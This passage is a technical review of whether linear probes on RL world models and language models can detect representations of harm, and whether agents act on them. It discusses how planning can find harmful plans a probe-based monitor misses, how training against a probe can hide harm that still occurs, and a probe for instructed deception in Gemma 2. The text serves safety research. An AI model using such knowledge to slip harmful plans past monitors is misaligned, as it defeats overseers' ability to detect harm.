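The closest tests with explicitly moral labels were done on language models. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) used people's judgements of everyday actions to score how typical each action is of ten categories, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from every layer of 23 language models. The best $R^2$ was only 0.26 for all ten categories together and 0.34 for care and harm. Even at 0.34, a probe's typical error is about 81% of the scores' standard deviation.

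The low scores may partly reflect the labels. A single person made each judgement, and no probe can predict differences of opinion between annotators that the text doesn't reveal. Li and colleagues also report that the average activations for clear cases of care and clear cases of harm pointed in similar directions in 18 of the 23 models. A linear probe could still separate the two. Both categories concern people's welfare, so their activations may share a large component but differ consistently along another direction.

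Recognising that a text has moral content at all is much easier. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) called this a low bar and trained six probes that each separate one kind of moral content, such as care or loyalty, from matched neutral sentences. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 64 training sentences, so it could have fitted almost any labels perfectly. The six probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. A probe for harm may therefore respond partly to moral content in general, and could raise a false alarm over a story about disloyalty.

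*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) tests whether a probe trained on one kind of moral judgement works on another. The researchers trained separate probes on scenarios about duty, consequences, virtue, justice and common sense. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy reached 95% for virtue and 84% for consequences. When they applied the common-sense probe to scenarios about justice, its accuracy fell almost to chance, but its confidence stayed high. Further checks showed that the probes depended partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. A probe for theft could likewise be confidently wrong about a broken promise, so its confidence would be a poor guide to whether a case resembles its training data.

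Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report better transfer in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They used short scenarios to find directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and these directions separated Reddit posts in a way that broadly matched human labels. Adding a direction to a model's activations also shifted its moral answers predictably. These results are compatible with the low scores in the study of 23 models, because separating posts about loyalty from other posts is easier than predicting how typical an action is of betrayal.

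An agent that has learned only from play may be quite different from a language model. Human writing is full of words like "mine" and "stole", and a language model has to predict when people will use them. Representing ownership and blame helps it do this, even if it represents them only as things people talk about. Agent A never reads such words, so representing theft helps it only if theft changes what it sees or the reward it gets. The successes with language models are therefore weak evidence about A. The failures may not carry over either, because a simulator can label exactly how many apples B lost, while the labels for text record people's opinions.

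### New policies

A probe usually learns from the situations that one policy produces. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025) comes close to testing what happens under another policy. Zahorodnii trained a recurrent world model on 10,000 episodes of the game Flappy Bird, played by an expert policy with occasional random behaviour. He then cut the model off from new observations and measured how fast its predictions went wrong. The rates were similar in expert games and in games with random actions.

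That is mildly encouraging for the world model, but Zahorodnii measured the model's prediction error and did not test whether a probe stayed accurate. The game also has only two actions. In the orchard, a new policy could lead A into situations its old policy never produced, such as a night visit to B's store.

Moving to a new task can change what the latent state contains. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, trained RSSMs on several robot tasks and added two grey boxes that wobbled in the background of each task without affecting anything. A linear probe for the boxes' state had an $R^2$ of 0.81 in the Lift task, but only 0.01 in Can and 0.07 in Square. If B's basket is as irrelevant to A as these boxes were to the robot, a probe's success in one orchard would be weak evidence that the model represents the basket in another.

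A policy that plans can make a probe less reliable, because its search may find harmful plans that the probe misses. Hegde and colleagues report that ordinary planners failed in their tasks, which they attribute to plans that exploited errors in the world model. They got better results by restricting the search to actions that the trained policy might produce. Suppose A considers 500 plans, of which 200 harm B and earn the most reward, and a probe blocks 99% of harmful plans. If the probe's errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one harmful plan gets through ($1 - 0.99^{200}$), and A will choose it. A probe used as a training target can also stop tracking its feature, because training may change the latent states so that the probe no longer detects harm that still occurs.

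### Imagined states

No observation corrects an imagined rollout after it begins, as *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes of its own rollouts. A probe trained on observed states can therefore receive imagined states unlike any in its training data.

Sampling is one possible cause. In DreamerV3, $z$ consists of many discrete variables, and the prior samples each one independently given $h$. Suppose A and B are equally likely to get the last apple, and one variable records whether A has it and another whether B does. In observed states, exactly one of them has it. In imagined states, both have it a quarter of the time, and neither does another quarter. A probe for "B went without" could have learned to check only whether A has the apple. It would be right on all the observed states but wrong on half of the imagined ones.

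Imagined states can still be good enough to act on. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) describes a driving model that switched between observing the road and imagining it. The model drove through a roundabout and swerved around a motorcyclist using plans based only on imagined states. These are selected examples, and they don't show whether a probe would have worked on the same states.

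A researcher could train the probe on imagined states by replaying recorded actions in the model and labelling each imagined state with what really happened. But if the model always imagines that a patch recovers after a theft, then whenever the real patch collapsed, these labels would train the probe to output "collapsed" for an imagined patch full of apples. The probe would forecast depletion better but would no longer show what the model predicts. To learn what the model predicts, the researcher has to train the probe on observed states and check separately, for example against decoded images, that it reads imagined states the same way.

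## Does the agent use what the probe finds?

Suppose a probe reads B's losses correctly in new orchards, under new policies and in imagined states. Agent A may still pick the same apples as it would if its latent state contained nothing about B. We need to separate three claims:

- The information is present. The latent state contains enough to work out what B lost.
- The world model's predictions depend on it. If the latent state recorded a different loss, the model would predict a different future for B.
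- The policy acts on it. If the latent state recorded a different loss, A would be more or less likely to take the apples.

A probe tests only whether the latent state contains the information. Testing whether the model's predictions or the agent's policy use it requires a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes the latent state and observes what follows. DreamerV3's world model and actor are separate networks that read the same vector, so they can be tested separately. To test the predictions, the researcher runs the edited state forward with a fixed list of actions and decodes B's basket. To test the policy, the researcher passes the edited state to the actor and compares its action probabilities with the original ones. Either the predictions or the policy can use the information without the other doing so. LeWM has no actor and chooses actions by comparing rollouts, so an edit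 can change the action only by changing the predictions.

### Removing a direction

If an agent uses a feature, removing it from the latent state should change what the agent does. For a probe direction $\hat w$ of length 1, the edit is

$$s' = s - (\hat w\cdot s)\,\hat w ,$$

which leaves every state with the same value, zero, along that direction. One removal is rarely enough, because other directions usually carry the same information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They applied the method to the language model BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

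| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

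A linear probe can accurately detect the start of a phrase from BERT's vectors, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Removing information about grammatical dependencies lowered accuracy by 87 points, but it meant removing 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions as a control lowered accuracy nearly as much. Most of the drop is therefore little evidence that BERT uses grammar to predict words.

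A finding that a model doesn't use a feature also applies only to the task and layer tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

Unchanged behaviour is evidence only if the removal worked. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a yes-or-no fact remained readable from one layer of a language model after the removal, with scores between 0.91 and 1.00, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion from the behaviour. The opposite failure is to remove too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both with separate probes that play no part in the edit. Completeness, $C$, is how fully the edit changes the target feature, and selectivity, $S$, is how little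 it changes others. They combine the two as

$$\frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

An edit with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 scores 0.64, and making no edit scores 0. In BERT, no method was reliable in every layer, and removing a feature was far less reliable than replacing its value with another. For B's loss, the extra probes should cover the apples on the tree and the time of day, since removing the feature could easily disturb both.

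### Adding a direction

A researcher can also add $\alpha\hat w$ to the latent state to make B's encoded loss larger instead of erasing it. The control adds a random vector of the same length. The Sokoban edits outperformed this control, but Cao's edit of a partner's goal mostly did not. The agent's behavior should also change in the expected way. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses tasks with a known hidden state, which makes it possible to check whether the edited policy switches to the action that the task's rules predict.

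A random direction can be too weak a control. In a memory of 8,192 numbers, on average only 1/8,192 of its squared length lies along any given direction that the actor reads, so changing the memory along it may not affect the actor at all. A direction for another feature, such as the number of apples in C's basket, is a stricter control.

The test also has to measure an outcome other than the probe's own score. *Reading the Room* (2026) removed a direction for "confusion" from the memory of a recurrent world model. The probe's score fell by 0.586, while 50 random directions changed it by about 0.001 on average. An immediate drop is almost guaranteed when the direction removed is the one the probe reads. The effect was still far outside the random range ten steps later, which is more informative because it had to persist through the model's own dynamics.

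Even a successful edit may work by pushing the network into a state it never reaches by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that two edits can produce the same behaviour through different internal states. This is a reason to take the new value from a real run.

### Swapping states between matched runs

Suppose two runs reach exactly the same image, but B planted the tree in the first and A planted it in the second. The researcher copies the memory $h$ from the first run (the donor) into the second (the recipient), as in the activation patching of Leela Chess Zero. If the model uses information about who planted the tree, its predictions and actions in the recipient run should follow the donor's history. As a control, the researcher copies $h$ from a donor in which A also planted the tree but other details differ. Both runs should use the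 same random draws, just as *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses the same action noise in its original and edited runs.

A swap of the whole memory can show that history matters without showing which part of the memory matters. To test the probe's direction, the researcher can copy only the donor's value along it:

$$s'_{\text{recipient}} = s_{\text{recipient}} + \big(\hat w\cdot s_{\text{donor}} - \hat w\cdot s_{\text{recipient}}\big)\hat w .$$

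*Reading the Room* includes a swap of this kind, with donors chosen to resemble the recipient in everything except the target direction.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) edited a navigation agent's hidden state both fully and partially. When the agent started with the hidden state it normally settles into later, its most common convergence time fell from about 250 steps to 50. Randomising one small group of dimensions in that state, while keeping the rest, brought the time back to about 250. The policy therefore needed the information in those dimensions.

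### A small edit that redirects a whole rollout

The most detailed test of whether a world model's predictions depend on part of its latent state comes from two papers on colliding discs. The first, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026), trained a recurrent model with a 192-dimensional state on two discs that bounce around a square arena. The model received noisy position and velocity values instead of images. Its training data included recordings in which the researchers had changed a disc's velocity partway through.

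They wanted to make the model predict such a change without showing it one. For 1,024 pairs of runs, they subtracted the ordinary latent state from the state after a velocity change, and found the few directions that best account for these differences. A linear formula then turns the current situation and the requested change into one coefficient $c_i$ per direction $u_i$, and the edit is

$$z' = z + c_1u_1 + c_2u_2 + c_3u_3 + c_4u_4 .$$

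The researchers make this edit once and let the model predict 12 steps without further observations. Editing four dimensions worked, while editing one or two did not, and they did not try three. In two of three newly trained copies of the model, the predictions followed the intended path both with and without collisions. The third copy fell short in episodes without collisions. Random edits of equal size failed in all three copies, and edits meant for the other disc or another time also failed to produce the intended future.

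Without such controls, the edits to position would have seemed to work. The intended edit passed the basic accuracy test in every copy, but so did a random edit and no edit at all, probably because the shifts were too small to move the true path outside the test's tolerance.

### Where the edit goes next

In *Compact but Moving* (September 2026), Chen and Liu followed the edit through the rollout. At each step they subtracted the unedited latent state from the edited one and called the difference the correction. They measured how much of its squared length still lay in the original four-dimensional plane. After one step, the share was only 0.8% to 13.7% across three copies of the model. A random four-dimensional plane would contain about 2.1% on average (4/192), so in some copies the original plane was barely distinguishable from a random one.

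The correction had moved, and the model's dynamics determine where. The Jacobian $J_k$ is a table of 192 by 192 numbers that gives the effect of a tiny change in each coordinate at step $k$ on each coordinate at step $k+1$. Multiplying the tables for successive steps carries a small change further forward:

$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1}\cdots J_1J_0\,\delta_0 .$$

Chen and Liu calculated the Jacobians along the *unedited* rollout and used them to carry the four original directions forward. The transported directions span a new plane at each step. This plane contained 86.9% to 97.4% of the correction after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after 12 steps, when the original plane contained 1.4% to 10.6%.

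They also tested whether the transported correction still does its job. They added the correction that the Jacobians predict to the unedited state at a later step, and restarted the model from there. If $e_F$, $e_P$ and $e_T$ are the errors of the unedited rollout, the originally edited rollout and the restarted one, each measured against the model's own prediction when it observes the changed velocity, the share of the improvement that survives is

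$$\frac{e_F - e_T}{e_F - e_P}.$$

Across nine copies of the model, each tested with and without changed collisions, the median ranged from 0.74 to 1.03 and was above 0.85 in 17 of the 18 tests. In 16 of the 18, the restart also beat all three controls of equal size: a reversed correction, a correction for the wrong disc, and one in another direction within the plane. The pattern also appeared in an LSTM, another type of recurrent network. There the correction needed six dimensions and came from the state the model reaches when it observes the change.

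In a related calculation, Chen and Liu computed how strongly each direction in the latent state affects the decoded positions and velocities over the next eight steps. For small nudges, this ranked 52 test directions almost perfectly by their real effect. For the full edit, the same kind of linear forecast was off by 19% to 116% of the true change. In the orchard, a researcher could use this calculation to check whether the probe's direction affects the predicted contents of B's basket, and then confirm the result with full-sized edits.

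### A probe direction fixed at one moment

A memory of two numbers shows what such movement can do to a probe. Suppose the first number records who planted a tree, 1 for A and −1 for B, and each update rotates the memory by a quarter turn, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ is always right at the moment of planting:

| Steps after planting | Memory if A planted | Memory if B planted | Probe's answer |
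|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Correct |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | Zero in both cases |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | Reversed |

The information is complete throughout. Removing the probe's direction after one step would erase nothing, and adding that direction after two steps would encode the wrong owner.

Liu and Chen found that the four directions from step 7 also worked, unchanged, for new edits at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. This is compatible with the later movement, because the model has just received an observation at each of those steps, and new information about velocity seems to enter the latent state in a similar place each time, then move elsewhere. A probe trained on the moment of planting might likewise detect every planting but fail to identify each tree's owner soon afterwards. Researchers should therefore report the probe's accuracy by time since the event and, if it falls,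 train separate probes for different delays.

The direction that encodes ownership may not move in this way. The model constantly uses velocity to make predictions, whereas who planted a tree never changes, and a gated recurrent unit can keep part of its memory by not overwriting it. The Jacobian for that part would then barely change the direction. Chen and Liu did not train probes, and a probe can sometimes read a feature from a small share of the latent state. Their model also had no policy and all its actions were zero, so the results concern only its predictions, and only those of physical variables.

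### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) provides evidence about which parts of a memory an agent acts on. Sobotka edits the network's weights instead of a single latent state, and searches for a circuit, a small subnetwork that can do the task with the other parameters switched off. As little as 0.16% of the original parameters was enough for full performance. The circuits formed early in training, and edits that targeted them changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

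Circuits allow a further test of whether the agent uses information about harm. If a probe can decode B's loss from the full agent but not from a circuit that performs the task equally well, the agent doesn't need that information for the task. The full agent might still use it, because the circuit shows what is sufficient for good performance, not everything that affects the agent's choices.

### A world model that remembers and an actor that forgets

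A world model can predict well while the agent's policy makes no use of its predictions. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 agents on four small grid-world tasks, one after another. The agents kept all their old experience, and the world model continued to train on it. In all three runs, the agent lost its skill at the second task, finding a way through a wall, with final scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 against a pass mark of 0.6.

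The world model's predictions for that task were intact. Nijjer measured how much more reward the model predicted at moments of success than at moments without reward. At the end of training, this difference was 99%, 106% and 101% of its original size. The reward head also predicted no reward when the forgetful agent failed.

Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined rollouts. DreamerV3's usual reinforcement learning did not restore the skill in any of the three runs. Training the actor to imitate the quarter of its imagined rollouts that the world model scored highest restored it in all three. The information was therefore sufficient for good behaviour, but the actor had not learned to act on it.

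The sample is small, and the forgotten skill had once earned reward, but the result is still a reason to worry about harm. If an actor can stop responding to information that would raise its own return, we have even less reason to expect it to respond to B's loss, which never affected that return.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* reports a similar gap for planners. Two versions of LeWM had the same linear-probe score on the block-pushing task, but one succeeded in 49% of attempts and the other in 93%.

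In Nijjer's experiments, when the actor's weights were frozen after the first task but the world model kept learning, the agent lost almost all of its skill at that task because the latent states had changed. A frozen probe could fail for the same reason, so researchers should retrain it for each version of the world model before concluding that a feature has disappeared.

### What the probe reads and what drives the output

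As in the Sokoban networks, a probe's direction can mix parts that the network uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma 2, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few components from a list of 16,384. They ranked the components by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in each one would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 components in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

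Next they removed 16 components at a time and counted how often the answer changed:

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Components near the top of both lists | 12.1% |
| Components most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Components with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Components that contribute most to the probe's score in practice | 17.6% |
| Random components | 0.8% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

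The 12% overlap understates the probe's relevance, since removing its whole direction changed more answers than removing any set of 16 components. The sensitivity ranking was itself a poor guide, because removing its top components changed even fewer answers than removing the probe's. Alignment does poorly because it doesn't measure how active a component is, and the selection that included activity did almost as well as the whole direction. So the model uses something the probe found, but the size of the probe's weights was a poor guide to which components matter.

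A causal effect also does not show what the feature represents in the model. In one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more accurate. Similarly, removing the "B's loss" direction might make A slower to pick any apples, which would show that the direction affects A's behaviour but not that A's behaviour responds to harm.

### An agent that represents harm and does not act on it

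We can now describe how such an agent would look. Suppose a researcher takes a state from the third morning, after A's theft, and swaps in the record of B's loss from a matched run in which B lost nothing:

| Test | Information present only | Predictions depend on it | Policy also acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for B's loss | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Run the edited state forward with fixed actions | B's predicted future stays the same | B's predicted future changes | B's predicted future changes |
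| Pass the edited state to the actor | Action probabilities stay the same | Action probabilities stay the same | Action probabilities change |
| Remove the record and let A play | A takes as many apples | A takes as many apples | A takes more or fewer |

The middle column shows the results for the agent in question. "The same" means no more change than the controls produce. The lack of change is credible only if two further checks succeed. Separate probes must confirm that the edit altered the record of B's loss, and a similar-sized edit to the record of something A needs, such as the apples left on the tree, must change A's actions. Otherwise the edit may have been too weak.

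For DreamerV3, part of the test is exact. The actor's first layer multiplies the latent state by a matrix $W$, so after an edit along $\hat w$ it computes

$$W(s + \alpha\hat w) = Ws + \alpha W\hat w .$$

If $W\hat w = 0$, an edit of any size along $\hat w$ leaves A's current action unchanged. The edit could still affect later actions by changing the memory, so the researcher should also track the agent's actions over several steps.

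If A's behaviour changes, A might be avoiding guarded trees rather than responding to B's loss, so the test should use a B who never retaliates. An actor that ignores B's loss is not necessarily dangerous. If training had penalised A for entering B's orchard, A might avoid it by location alone. A would then leave the apples there untouched without using any record of harm, but this would not protect a tree B planted elsewhere.
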